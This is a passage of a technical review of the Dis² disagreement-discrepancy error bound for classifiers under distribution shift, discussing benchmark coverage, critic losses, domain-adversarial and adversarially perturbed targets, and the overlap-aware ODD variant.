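Marchant and colleagues warn against reading much into single rows, since they ran each case once and several steps involve chance. But the differences are large and match the theory's ranking of the losses. Training the critic better also loosens the bound. On the CIFAR-100 images, the bound rises from 94% with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss to 100% with the new one, which makes it vacuous, although the true error is only 33%.

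The re-run also conflicts with the 2023 comparison, in which the same formula did slightly worse than Rosenfeld and Garg's. One possible reason is numerical. When q is very close to 1, a computer may round 1 − q to zero, which Marchant and colleagues avoided by working with logarithms throughout. The two comparisons also summarise their results differently, one by averages and the other mainly by how often each loss came first. Neither explanation has been tested, so it seems sensible to train critics with both losses and keep the largest held-out discrepancy.

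Ginsberg and colleagues use the same kind of objective to test for harmful shift. They train a critic to disagree with a deployed classifier on new data, and raise an alarm if the critic disagrees more than it would on source data. Marchant and colleagues tried both losses in this test on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The new loss raised this area from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 target records, and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20.

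### Consistency does not cover linear critics

All these consistency results assume the critic can be any function, but the bound uses linear critics. A linear critic can't choose its scores separately at each input, because changing a weight to increase disagreement at one input also changes the scores at others. Analysing inputs one at a time therefore no longer determines which critic has the lowest loss.

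Marchant and colleagues acknowledge the restriction. They note that a stronger property, consistency within a given class of functions, has mostly been proved for simple classes such as linear models, and that no such analysis exists for deep networks. This is less of an excuse for Dis², because the deep network stays fixed and the critic is a linear model.

The earlier one-dimensional example shows how much can go wrong. The source is uniform on [0, 1], half the target lies on [−1, 0] and half on [1, 2], and ĥ assigns 1 to inputs above 0.5. The best threshold critic has a discrepancy of 0.5. With only two classes, the losses of Pagliardini, Ginsberg, and Rosenfeld and Garg are the same up to a constant factor, and Marchant and colleagues' consistency result is sound.

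Suppose we train a linear critic, whose score is a slope times x plus a constant, with unlimited data. The problem is symmetric about 0.5, because reflecting the line about that point and swapping the two classes leaves the surrogate unchanged. The surrogate is strictly convex here, so it has a single minimum, and the critic at that minimum must share the symmetry and have its cut-off at exactly 0.5. The target points lie further from 0.5 than the source points and so have more influence on the slope, which makes the critic assign 1 below the cut-off and 0 above it. It disagrees with ĥ on the entire target and the entire source, so its discrepancy is 1 − 1 = 0.

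The bound is then 0 before the sampling term, although a threshold critic with a discrepancy of 0.5 exists. If the true labels are 0 on the right-hand interval and match ĥ elsewhere, the target error is 0.5 and the bound fails, though it would have been valid with the best critic. More data would not help, nor would new starting points if every run continued to the minimum. Stopping early might help, because a critic that starts with the same direction and its cut-off at 0 has a discrepancy of 0.5, which it loses as the cut-off moves towards 0.5, even while its surrogate loss improves. A team should therefore measure the held-out discrepancy throughout training and keep the largest value, whatever the surrogate loss at that point.

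## What the benchmark tests showed, and how the choice of critic class changed them

A poorly trained critic or too small a critic class can make the bound fail, so only tests on data with known target labels can show how often it holds. Rosenfeld and Garg ran such tests in 2023, computing each bound without the target labels and then using the labels to measure the classifier's actual error on the target data.

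### The shifts and the classifiers

They list 11 image datasets, which provide 32 shifts.

| Dataset | Source | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original photographs | Newly collected photographs; frost; pixelation; altered saturation |
| CIFAR-100 | Original photographs | Fog; motion blur; altered contrast; spatter |
| Entity13, Entity30, Living17 and Nonliving26 (the BREEDS group) | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes; newly collected images of the same subtypes; newly collected images of other subtypes |
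| Office-Home | Product photographs | Art; clip art; everyday photographs |
| DomainNet | Photographs | Paintings; sketches; clip art |
| VisDA | Computer-generated images | Two sets of real images |
| FMoW | Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2013–2016; 2016–2018 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue from three hospitals | Two other hospitals |

In the BREEDS datasets, a class such as "bird" might contain some species in the source and different ones in the target.

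Rosenfeld and Garg used five methods to train ResNets and DenseNets, which are common image networks that are small by current standards. One method was ordinary training on the source labels. BN-adapt also uses target inputs to recompute the statistics that normalise the network's internal values. FixMatch trains on target inputs as well, using the network's confident predictions as labels. The other two, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial. Rosenfeld and Garg report results for these two separately because they expected the critic assumption to fail more often there, and coverage with critics on the logits did drop to 75%.

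The published coverage figures for the other three methods are consistent with 90 cases, three classifiers on each of 30 shifts. Leaving out Camelyon17 reduces the 32 shifts to 30. The data that Rosenfeld and Garg released also seem to lack Camelyon17, since Mishra and Liu, who reused the data in *ODD*, list only the other ten datasets. So the totals probably include no tumour classifier, although the paper names medicine among its applications.

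### Results for features and logits

Rosenfeld and Garg set δ to 0.01 and used three measures. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true error does not exceed the bound. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the bound and the true error, which is the average looseness if every bound holds. *Average overestimation* is the average amount by which the invalid bounds overstated the classifier's accuracy.

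The benchmark tests also included four methods that estimate the error from the classifier's confidence. These are the results without domain-adversarial training, from the conference version of the paper.

| Method | Coverage | Mean absolute error | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dis², critic on features | 100% | 0.281 | None |
| Dis², critic on logits | 98.9% | 0.149 | 0.001 |
| Dis², critic on logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 0.089 | 0.077 |
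| Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) | 28.9% | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) | 25.5% | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| Difference of Confidences | 16.7% | 0.106 | 0.124 |
| Average Confidence | 10.0% | 0.109 | 0.119 |

The paper's appendix and Rosenfeld and Garg's first preprint both give a mean error of 0.083 instead of 0.089 for the logits without the sampling term. The difference does not affect any conclusion.

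As expected, the larger critic class, which uses features instead of logits, gave a safer but looser bound. It removed the one failure among the 90 cases and raised the average bound by about 13 percentage points. For a classifier with 30% error on the target data, a typical bound would be about 45% with logits and 58% with features.

Even the tighter of these bounds is too loose for many purposes. If a hospital tolerates an error of at most 15%, its classifier would have to make almost no mistakes at the new site for the average logit bound to fall below that limit. But Rosenfeld and Garg found that the bounds remained valid and informative on shifts that lowered accuracy by as much as 70 points.

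The evidence for high coverage is also limited. If the 90 cases were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence, even with only one observed failure. The uncertainty is larger than this because the cases are not independent. Three classifiers were tested on each shift, and several shifts share a source.

### How much the sampling term contributes

The table contains enough information to work out how much of the looseness comes from the critic and how much from the sampling term. The mean absolute error counts every gap as positive, whereas an invalid bound lies below the true error. To get the average amount by which the bounds exceed the true error, we therefore subtract the invalid cases twice:

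average excess = mean absolute error − 2 × (share invalid) × (average overestimation).

For the logits, this gives 0.149 with the sampling term and 0.089 − 2 × 0.244 × 0.077 = 0.051 without it. The sampling term therefore adds about 0.10 on average, or two thirds of the total looseness. It is this large because some BREEDS targets have very few images.

A team with plenty of data can thus expect a considerably tighter bound than the benchmark average, but not coverage of 98.9% as well. Without the sampling term, the bound was too low in 22 of the 90 cases, so the term made up the difference in about 21 of them. Some of these shortfalls must be due to chance, particularly where the target has only 68 images. With 10,000 examples on each side, however, the whole sampling term is only 0.034, so a shortfall of 0.077, the average among the invalid cases, would be hard to attribute to chance. In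 such a case the critic assumption is probably false, and more data would not make the bound valid.

This weakens an argument that Rosenfeld and Garg make for their method, Dis². They say that chance in the samples determines which of their bounds fail, whereas a rival method fails on shifts that do not suit it and would keep failing with more data. Their claim about Dis² is true only where the critic assumption holds.

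They also describe the bound as valid "effectively 100% of the time", meaning that the share of invalid bounds never exceeded δ for values of δ up to 0.20. This test is fairly easy to pass because the sampling term shrinks slowly as δ rises. At δ = 0.20 it is still 59% as large as at δ = 0.01, so the bound can hold even when the assumption is moderately violated.

### The re-runs of 2025

Mishra and Liu obtained almost the same results when they trained new critics for *ODD*. Coverage was 100% with the features and 98.9% with the logits, and the mean errors were 0.284 and 0.153. Without the sampling term, the logits gave 68.1% coverage and a mean error of 0.100. The calculation above again gives an average sampling term of about 0.10. The one invalid logit bound was 1.7 points too low, compared with 0.1 in the original test, so the tiny overestimation reported in 2023 is not necessarily typical.

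This confirms that other researchers can reproduce the critic training. It is not independent evidence about new classifiers, because Mishra and Liu used features from the networks that Rosenfeld and Garg had already trained.

Marchant and colleagues also plotted the share of invalid bounds against δ in their re-run for *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*. The share exceeded δ when δ was small, both with their own loss and with Rosenfeld and Garg's. Their classifiers included domain-adversarial ones, which probably explains some or all of the difference from the 2023 plot. Their own loss came closer to the desired rate for most values of δ, as expected of a loss that finds larger discrepancies.

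### Could a confidence-based estimate do as well?

ATC, the most accurate of the rival methods, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs below the same threshold. On average, this estimate was within 7 points of the true error, less than half the mean error of the logit bound. An unbiased estimator would overestimate the error about as often as it underestimates it, so its coverage would be around 50%. ATC's coverage of 28.9% indicates that it systematically underestimates the error.

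Adding a safety margin to each estimate could correct the optimism. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this by leaving out one dataset at a time. They used the labelled results on the others to find the constant that would give a desired coverage, then added it to the estimates for the omitted dataset.

| Method | Desired coverage | Actual coverage | Mean absolute error | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
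| ATC with margin | 95% | 94.4% | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| COT with margin | 95% | 94.4% | 0.140 | 0.065 |
| ATC with margin | 99% | 97.8% | 0.309 | 0.127 |
| COT with margin | 99% | 95.6% | 0.232 | 0.048 |
| Dis², critic on logits | – | 98.9% | 0.150 | 0.001 |

At a desired coverage of 95%, the adjusted methods do nearly as well as Dis². They fail in five of 90 cases, compared with one for Dis², and their mean error is similar or slightly smaller. Their failures are larger, though, averaging 6 to 9 points. Dis² has a clearer advantage when failures must be very rare, because the margins meant to give 99% coverage make the adjusted estimates much looser than the Dis² bound and still don't achieve that coverage. The adjustment also requires labelled target data from other shifts, which Dis² doesn't need.

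### Critics restricted to fewer principal components

The logits gave a tighter bound with little loss of coverage. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried shrinking the critic class further using *principal components*, the directions in feature space along which the data vary most. They trained critics on all of the components, then on only the top quarter, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and 1/128. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the smallest set contains four directions.

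The bounds fell as the number of components fell, and eventually they were invalid on a large fraction of the shifts. On one shift that the paper examines more closely, the bound failed only with the smallest set of components. The bounds therefore tighten for a while before they become invalid, at a point that presumably differs between shifts. A team without labels would see the bound keep falling but couldn't tell when it had become invalid.

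Rosenfeld and Garg call this way of shrinking the class crude but do not explain why the logits work so much better. One likely reason is that a critic on the logits can always copy ĥ exactly by leaving the scores as they are. It can then give up a little agreement on the source to disagree on the target. A critic on four components usually can't reproduce ĥ's choices among dozens of classes, so it has to disagree with ĥ on many source images. For example, if a critic on the logits disagrees with ĥ on 2% of the source and 40% of the target, the discrepancy is 0.38. If a critic on four components disagrees on 25% and 45%, the discrepancy is only 0.20, although this critic disagrees more often on the target. If the class is so small that every critic disagrees more on the source than on the target, the bound before the sampling term falls below the source error.

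### A validity score from the training curve

Rosenfeld and Garg noticed that critics behaved differently during training once the critic class had become too small. With all the features, a critic's agreement with ĥ on the source rose to its maximum almost at once and then declined slowly. With few components, the agreement rose slowly and often dropped along the way. They used this difference to define a score that needs no target labels.

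Let a_i be the rate at which the critic agrees with ĥ on the source after the i-th pass through the training data, and let m be the pass at which this rate is highest. The *validity score* is

V = a_m / (a_1 + |a_2 − a_1| + |a_3 − a_2| + … + |a_m − a_(m−1)|).

If agreement goes from 0.80 to 0.95 to 0.98, the denominator is 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.98 and the score is 1. If it goes from 0.30 to 0.50, 0.40, 0.60, 0.55 and then 0.70, the absolute changes add up to 0.70, the denominator is 1.00 and the score is 0.70.

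The formula has a simpler equivalent. Let F be the sum of all the falls in agreement before the maximum. The rises must then add up to a_m − a_1 + F, so the denominator is a_m + 2F, and

V = a_m / (a_m + 2F).

The score therefore depends only on how much the agreement falls during training, relative to its maximum. Slow training gets a perfect score if the agreement never falls, even though slow training was part of what Rosenfeld and Garg wanted to detect.

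Across different numbers of components, the score rose roughly linearly with the amount by which the bound exceeded the true error. Bounds with high scores tended to be valid but loose, while those with low scores tended to be tight or invalid. Rosenfeld and Garg then kept only the bounds whose score was above a threshold.

| Bounds used | Mean absolute error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, no score | 0.15 | 99% |
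| Components, score above 0.95 | 0.14 | 96% |
| Components, score above 0.90 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Components, score above 0.80 | 0.10 | 73% |

A lower threshold gives more accurate but less reliable bounds, so a team could choose a threshold according to how much risk it accepts. But the benefit is small, since leaving the sampling term out of the ordinary logit bound gave a mean error of 0.089 and coverage of 75.6%. Both figures are better than those in the last row of the table, and this method requires no score.

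No theorem connects the score to the validity of the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg say that it was the first measure they tried, and they judged it on the same benchmarks that had led them to it. Its value also depends on how the critic is trained. A higher learning rate can cause more setbacks, and measuring the agreement more often can reveal falls that cancel out over a full pass, so a threshold chosen in one set-up may not suit another. The score describes a critic's behaviour only on the source, so a hospital can't use it to detect a revised labelling criterion.

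### Confirming the assumption afterwards

The validity score is meant to predict whether the bound will hold. Researchers who have target labels can instead use the after-the-fact test described earlier, which requires the sum of source error and discrepancy to exceed the measured target error by a set margin. With 10,000 examples each from the source and target and δ set to one in a million, the margin is about 0.074. About 70 cases had enough target examples for the test, so the pass rates of 55.7% for features and 25.7% for logits correspond to 39 and 18 cases.

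The average excesses calculated above help to explain these rates. Before the sampling term was included, the logit bounds exceeded the true error by only about 0.05 on average. That is less than the margin even with 10,000 examples on each side, so only a looser-than-average bound can pass. The feature bounds exceeded the true error by about 0.18 on average, so many more cases pass.

The test therefore tends to confirm the assumption where the bound is least precise. If the bound exceeds the true error by 2 points, confirming the assumption takes about 138,000 examples on each side.

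Reversing the inequality gives a test that can refute the assumption. If the measured target error exceeds the sum by more than the margin, the assumption is almost certainly false for that critic. Rosenfeld and Garg report no such case. With the logits, then, about 18 cases support the assumption, none refutes it, and about 52 remain undecided. In some of the undecided cases, the assumption could be false by a few points, which would be consistent with the results without the sampling term.

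Keeping the critic with the largest held-out discrepancy makes the bound more cautious, but it also makes this test easier to pass, which the paper doesn't discuss. The test becomes easier because a discrepancy that is too high by chance counts in the assumption's favour. With k critics, the probability of a false confirmation can be up to k times δ. Even with the 30 critics per case that Mishra and Liu trained in *ODD*, the chance of any false confirmation among 70 cases would be at most 0.2%, so the confirmations are secure.

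### Text, medical data and larger models

All of the 2023 tests used images, and if Camelyon17 is indeed missing from the totals, every dataset included has at least ten classes. The good results for logits therefore give little reason to expect similar results for a tumour classifier, which has only two classes.

Mishra and Liu added one two-class test on text, using the toxic-comment task CivilComments. The target was the comments labelled as mentioning Black people, and the source was the remaining comments. The classifier was a linear layer on the outputs of BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. Its accuracy was about 75% on the source and 65% on the target. The Dis² bound implied a target accuracy of at least 58%, so it was valid and only about 7 points too pessimistic. This result is encouraging for classifiers built on the frozen features of a pretrained model, for which the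 retraining studies gave no support, but it covers only one shift and one classifier.

The heart-disease experiment by Marchant and colleagues tested the detection of harmful shifts, not the bound, so it can't show whether the critic assumption holds for tabular medical records.

Disagreement has to be defined separately for language models that write free text, because they do not choose from a short list of classes. Two answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing, so counting any difference as a disagreement would make almost every critic appear to disagree. Mishra and Liu leave this definition to future work.

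## Where the bound has failed

### Features that hide the shift

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted from the critic assumption alone that their bound would be less reliable after domain-adversarial training. This training uses unlabelled target inputs to train a *discriminator* alongside the classifier. The discriminator predicts from an input's features whether the input came from the source or the target. The network learns features that let the classifier classify the labelled source data correctly but make the discriminator fail. This is meant to make a classifier that works on the source features also work on the target features.

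A critic with a large discrepancy could serve as a discriminator, so training that defeats discriminators also limits critics. Suppose that inputs come from source and target in equal numbers. The rule is to answer "target" whenever the critic disagrees with ĥ, and "source" whenever it agrees. This rule is right on a share ε_T(ĥ, h′) of the target inputs and a share 1 − ε_S(ĥ, h′) of the source inputs, so its accuracy is

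[ε_T(ĥ, h′) + 1 − ε_S(ĥ, h′)] / 2 = (1 + Δ(ĥ, h′)) / 2.

The critic in the earlier worked example had a discrepancy of 0.28, so it could be used to tell old hospitals from new with 64% accuracy. If no critic can be used to do this with more than 55% accuracy, no critic has a discrepancy above 0.10. A classifier with 5% source error then has an error bound of at most 15% before the sampling term is added, even if its true target error is 60%.

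In practice the limit is less strict. The rule combines the critic's answer with ĥ's, and a simple discriminator may be unable to represent that combination. A new discriminator may also be able to distinguish the two domains even when the one used in training cannot. Domain-adversarial training therefore tends to lower the largest discrepancy but doesn't guarantee a small one. The method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, described earlier, trains features to lower a version of the discrepancy itself, so the bound should be even less reliable for that method. The 2023 tests did not include it.

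### Identical features, wrong answers

An extreme case shows how far the bound can fall short. Suppose that half of the patches contain tumour, both at the old hospitals and at the new one. The network gives source patches with tumour the feature value A and those without tumour the value B, so ĥ makes no mistakes on the source. The new hospital has two scanners, which each produce half of its patches. The network gives the correct values to patches from one scanner but swaps A and B for patches from the other.

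Half of the source patches and half of the target patches now have the value A, so the two feature distributions are identical. Every critic is a function of the features, so it disagrees with ĥ equally often on source and target, and its discrepancy is 0. With 10,000 source examples and 10,000 target examples, the bound is 3.4%, all of it from the sampling term. The true target error is 50%, because ĥ is wrong on every patch from the second scanner.

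Domain-adversarial training cannot prevent this outcome. The classifier fits the source labels perfectly and no discriminator can do better than guessing, but the same would be true of a network that handled both scanners correctly.

The true labelling is still a single function of the image, but it is no longer a function of the features, since some patches with the value A contain tumour and others do not. A richer critic class on the same features would therefore not help, although allowing functions with three changes of class did repair the bound in the earlier one-dimensional example.

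Matching the features can also force errors when class frequencies differ between source and target. Suppose half the source patches contain tumour but only 20% of the target patches do. If the feature distributions are identical, ĥ predicts tumour on half of the target patches, so at least 30% of its target predictions are wrong. The bound still equals the source error plus the sampling term. A hospital that knows roughly how common tumour is could notice this, because ĥ would predict it far too often. The same check would miss the errors in the swapped-scanner example, where ĥ predicts tumour at the correct rate.

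### Results after domain-adversarial training

For the two domain-adversarial methods, DANN and CDAN, the conference version of Rosenfeld and Garg's paper gives these results.

| Method | Coverage | Mean absolute error | Average overestimation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dis², critic on features | 100% | 0.192 | None |
| Dis², critic on logits | 75.0% | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| Dis², critic on logits, no sampling term | 43.3% | 0.064 | 0.089 |
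| Confidence Optimal Transport | 16.7% | 0.081 | 0.095 |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 13.3% | 0.085 | 0.097 |

Rosenfeld and Garg's first preprint gives an average overestimation of 0.053 for the logits, with the same coverage. The percentages fit 15 invalid logit bounds in 60 cases (two classifiers on each of 30 shifts). That is a quarter of the cases, and one of the 90 cases without domain-adversarial training also failed. Both results contradict a footnote in the paper, which describes the violations as few and confined to representations from domain-adversarial training. However, the invalid bounds were about 5 points too low on average, compared with about 10 points for the confidence-based estimates that were too low.

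Coverage of 75% makes the logit critics look better than they were. Without the sampling term, the bound's average excess, by the formula used earlier, is 0.064 − 2 × 0.567 × 0.089 = −0.037. The critics' discrepancies were therefore about 4 points smaller, on average, than the real increase in error. For the other training methods, they were about 5 points larger. The sampling term added roughly 11 points, which kept most of the bounds valid. With much larger samples, most of that addition would disappear, and coverage would probably be closer to 43%.

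When the critics used the features, their bounds held in all 60 cases. If the networks had lost the information that separates right from wrong answers, as in the example of the two scanners, these bounds would have failed too. The immediate problem was therefore that the logits gave the critic too little information.

But the representation also matters. After domain-adversarial training, the bound's average excess over the true error was about 9 points lower with features and 8 points lower with logits than after the other training methods. The feature bounds remained valid because they had been looser to begin with. Without the sampling term of about 11 points, their average excess is only about 8 points, and some individual bounds may have had none. The feature bounds all held here, but that doesn't show that critics on the features are safe after every kind of domain-adversarial training.

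Poor training of the critics also explains part of the failure. In their re-run for *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant and colleagues counted 13 invalid bounds among the domain-adversarial classifiers with the 2023 loss and 6 with their own. The critics come from the same class of linear functions of the logits under both losses, so in at least seven cases that class contained a critic good enough to make the bound valid, and training with the older loss missed it. In the other six, the class may not contain such a critic, or training may still have failed to find it.

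A user who knows that the network was trained adversarially can suspect a problem before computing anything. To see how serious it is, the user can freeze the network's features and train a new discriminator on them, then do the same with a network trained only on the source labels. If the discriminator reaches 95% accuracy on the source-only network's features but 55% on the adversarial ones, the small discrepancy reflects the training method and is little evidence that the shift is mild.

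A method's name is a less reliable guide to whether the bound will fail. BN-adapt also adjusts the network to the target inputs, but Rosenfeld and Garg grouped it with ordinary training, a group in which only one logit bound failed.

The user can also choose a different critic. Evidence supports using critics on the network's own features, although they give a looser bound. The user could instead give the critic the features of the ordinarily trained network and still compare its answers with those of the deployed one. The theorem permits this because its proof doesn't depend on how the critic computes its answers. Such a critic might even detect the swapped scanner, if the ordinary network's features distinguish the two scanners. But the critics in both studies used only the evaluated network's own features or logits, so the results don't show how well this would work.

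### More failures than δ allows

The 2023 claim that the share of invalid bounds never exceeded δ covers only the 90 cases without domain-adversarial training. When the other 60 are included, 16 of the 150 logit bounds (10.7%) failed at δ = 0.01, which allows a failure rate of 1%.

In an appendix, Rosenfeld and Garg write that the critic assumption would be rigorously shown to be false if the share of invalid bounds exceeded δ by more than chance can explain. They write that this never occurred in their experiments, which is true only if DANN and CDAN are excluded. If the assumption had held in all 60 of those cases, the expected number of failures would have been at most 0.6. By Markov's inequality, which doesn't require the cases to be independent, the probability of 15 or more failures would be at most 0.6/15, or 4%. If the cases were independent, it would be less than one in a billion.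 By the paper's own criterion, the assumption was therefore almost certainly false for some of these classifiers.

This also helps to interpret the re-run, in which the bound failed more often than allowed under both losses when δ was small. Marchant and colleagues do not state whether their plot of violation rates includes the domain-adversarial classifiers. If it does, the 13 and 6 failures among these classifiers alone are 10% and 4.6% of the 130 cases. Both rates are well above a δ of 0.01, and the first is close to the 10.7% from 2023. The two studies would then agree, and the re-run would give no new reason to distrust the bound after ordinary training. If the plot excludes these classifiers, it shows failures that the 2023 results did not.

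Requiring a higher confidence level doesn't solve this problem. With 10,000 examples on each side, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the bound by less than one percentage point, but the invalid logit bounds in the domain-adversarial tests were about 5 points too low.

### Target data chosen to break the bound

The argument for the critic assumption depends on nobody having chosen the target to make ĥ fail. Marchant and colleagues tested what happens when someone does. They used nine image datasets, with classifiers trained in the ordinary way on source labels and critics on the logits. Eight came from the 2023 tests. The ninth, a set of wildlife camera photographs called iWildCam, replaced Camelyon17, a two-class task on which the losses being compared are equivalent, so this test included no tumour classifier either.

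They altered 0%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the target images, changing each pixel by a small amount. The changes were meant to make ĥ wrong more often while the critic still agreed with it, which would raise the true error but not the bound. Changes this small should not change an image's correct label, so source and target still share a labelling.

The next table counts invalid bounds over 17 of the source–target pairs in the paper's tables. The last column gives the count if a team trains critics with both losses and keeps the higher bound.

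| Share of target altered | Invalid with the 2023 loss | Invalid with the new loss | Invalid with the higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | At least 9 | At least 4 | At least 4 |

Marchant and colleagues report that their loss had the fewest violations at every share, but this is not true in the first row. The exception is the shift to other subtypes in Entity13, one of the BREEDS datasets, where the true error was 46.5%. The new loss gave a bound of 44.2%, which was too low, while the older one gave 48.4%. A better critic existed in the same class, so the failure came from the training, and using both losses would have prevented it.

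The bound failed in at least five pairs on unaltered data when the critic was trained with Ginsberg and colleagues' loss. The 2023 loss gave a valid bound in each of these pairs, so poor training of the critic again explains the failures. A user who tried several losses would have seen widely different bounds.

As the altered share grew, the bounds hardly responded to the rising error.

| Target | Share altered | True error | Bound, 2023 loss | Bound, new loss |
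|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 0% | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| | 50% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10, frost | 0% | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| | 50% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 51.9% |
| Entity13, other subtypes | 0% | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| | 50% | 69.7% | 44.9% | 47.0% |
| FMoW, 2016–2018 | 0% | 47.1% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| | 50% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 92.5% |

In these four pairs the error rose by 19 to 26 points, while no bound rose by more than 3 and several fell. The bounds that stayed valid did so because they had been loose before the attack. With the new loss, the bound was already 100% on unaltered data in seven of the 17 pairs, so it could not fail there but also gave no information. In the other ten pairs, when half the images were altered, at least four bounds failed with the new loss and at least nine failed with the 2023 loss.

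When a quarter of the images were altered, the bound from the 2023 loss failed in six pairs. The new loss gave a valid bound in four of them, so those failures came from training the critic. The other two pairs, Entity13 and Entity30, failed with both losses. This suggests that the logits no longer allowed a large enough discrepancy, although a better loss might have found one.

The bound probably failed for a reason similar to the one in the example of the two scanners. An altered picture of a dog may produce logits typical of source pictures of cats. A critic that agrees with ĥ on the source cats will then also label the dog a cat, so the mistake adds nothing to the discrepancy. Critics trained on the full features might do better, as they did after domain-adversarial training, but this test used only logits.

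These results show that the argument needs its premise about the target, at least for critics on logits, but not that natural shifts resemble attacks. The higher of the two bounds was valid in all 17 pairs on unaltered data, and it failed in only one pair when one image in eight was altered. A bound with enough slack can still hold when a small number of inputs are badly chosen. The test also assumed a powerful attacker, who knew the true labels and the classifier's scores and could alter the data used to both train and evaluate the critic.

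The bound would have given a user little warning, because it barely changed as the error rose. It is more useful to ask who supplies the target data and whether they gain from the classifier's mistakes. Spammers and fraudsters do gain, and they adapt to the filters they face. Hospitals don't gain from a tumour classifier's mistakes, so such a classifier is in less danger from this kind of failure than from features that hide the difference between hospitals.

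## Leaving out the region where source and target overlap

After ordinary training the Dis² bound usually holds, but when the critic takes the logits as input, the bound exceeds the true error by about 15 percentage points on average. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu attribute part of this looseness to a conflict in the critic's training: where source and target inputs coincide, the source term of the loss rewards the critic for agreeing with ĥ while the target term rewards it for disagreeing. They argue that this makes training unstable and makes critics disagree with ĥ more than necessary. Their method, *overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy* (ODD), reduces the reward for disagreement in this overlap.

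The discrepancy involves less conflict than the loss does. As derived earlier, the best unrestricted critic disagrees with ĥ wherever the target is denser, and its answer affects the discrepancy everywhere except where the two densities are equal. In the stain example, medium patches make up 30% of the data at both the old hospitals and the new one. A critic that disagrees with ĥ only on the dark patches has a discrepancy of 0.50. Disagreeing on the medium patches as well is unnecessary, but it doesn't change the discrepancy or the bound.

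### The overlap set and the added assumption

For a chosen density α, the *overlap set* D_α contains every input x with p_S(x) > α and p_T(x) > α. Any discrepancy then splits exactly into two parts:

Δ(h, h′) = Δ_out(h, h′) + Δ_in(h, h′).

The overlap-aware discrepancy, Δ_out, is the share of all target inputs that lie outside D_α and on which h and h′ disagree, minus the corresponding share of all source inputs. Δ_in is the same difference for inputs inside D_α.

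Mishra and Liu replace the critic assumption with two others:

- Outside the overlap, the critic does at least as badly by ĥ as the true labels do: Δ_out(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ_out(ĥ, h′).
- Inside the overlap, the mistakes of ĥ make up no larger a share of the target than of the source: Δ_in(ĥ, y*) ≤ 0.

Together with the identity for the target error, these give

ε_T(ĥ) = ε_S(ĥ) + Δ_out(ĥ, y*) + Δ_in(ĥ, y*) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ_out(ĥ, h′).

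With finite samples, the theorem adds the same sampling term as before. The published proof applies the second assumption to the critic instead of y*, but the theorem follows from the argument above.

Mishra and Liu justify the second assumption by arguing that ĥ has seen plenty of source data in the overlap and should do well there, whichever distribution an input comes from. The strength of this assumption depends on α. If we treat the stain proportions as densities, only the medium patches lie in the overlap at α = 0.2, and the best unrestricted critic still reaches 0.50. At α = 0.05, every patch lies in the overlap, so Δ_out is 0 for every critic and the bound equals the source error. The second assumption then amounts to the claim that ĥ does no worse on the target than on the source. Mishra and Liu say that α should ideally be the smallest value for which the assumption holds on held-out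 data, but checking this requires target labels.

### A change of mixture inside the overlap

Suppose that patches show two kinds of tissue, both common enough at every hospital to lie in the overlap. At old and new hospitals alike, ĥ errs on 2% of the first kind and 30% of the second. The old hospitals' patches are 90% first kind and 10% second, while the new hospital has equal numbers of each. The errors are

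- source: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%,
- target: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

Δ_in(ĥ, y*) is therefore 11.2 points, and the second assumption fails even though only the mixture has changed. With 10,000 examples on each side, the overlap-aware bound is 4.8% + 3.4% = 8.2%, about half the true error. An ordinary critic that disagrees with ĥ on all tissue of the second kind and none of the first has a discrepancy of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the critic class contains such a function, the Dis² bound is valid but loose, at least 44.8% before the sampling term.

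With plenty of source data in a region, the team can measure how often ĥ errs there, but ĥ can still err often. The assumption also compares mistakes in the overlap as a share of all inputs, not the error rate within the overlap. If ĥ errs on 10% of the overlap under both distributions, but the overlap holds 50% of the source and 80% of the target, the mistakes there grow from 5% of source inputs to 8% of target inputs, and the assumption fails again.

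When source and target share a labelling, a team could estimate the error rate inside the overlap from the labelled source examples instead of assuming it. The team would weight each source mistake there by p_T(x)/p_S(x). In the example, the weights are 0.5/0.9 for the first kind of tissue and 0.5/0.1 for the second, and the weighted mistakes add up to 16%, the true target error. However, this density ratio is hard to estimate for images, and large weights magnify chance variation. Mishra and Liu do not try this correction.

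### Weighting by a domain classifier

Estimating densities is difficult with many input dimensions, so α does not appear in the algorithm at all. It works as follows.

1. Train a *domain classifier* to tell source inputs from target inputs, using the same features or logits that the critic will receive. For the benchmarks, Mishra and Liu used a small three-layer network and equal numbers of source and target inputs.
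2. For each target input x, record s(x), the probability that the domain classifier gives to its being target data.
3. Start the critic as a copy of ĥ.
4. Train the critic to minimise the average agreement loss over the source plus the average of s(x) times the disagreement loss over the target.

Disagreement on an input that clearly comes from the target counts in full, and disagreement on an input that could equally well come from the source counts half. The source loss is unweighted, because weighting it would leave little penalty for the critic disagreeing with ĥ in the overlap. This choice made little difference on the benchmarks, where the mean error was 0.124 with both terms weighted and 0.122 with only the target term weighted.

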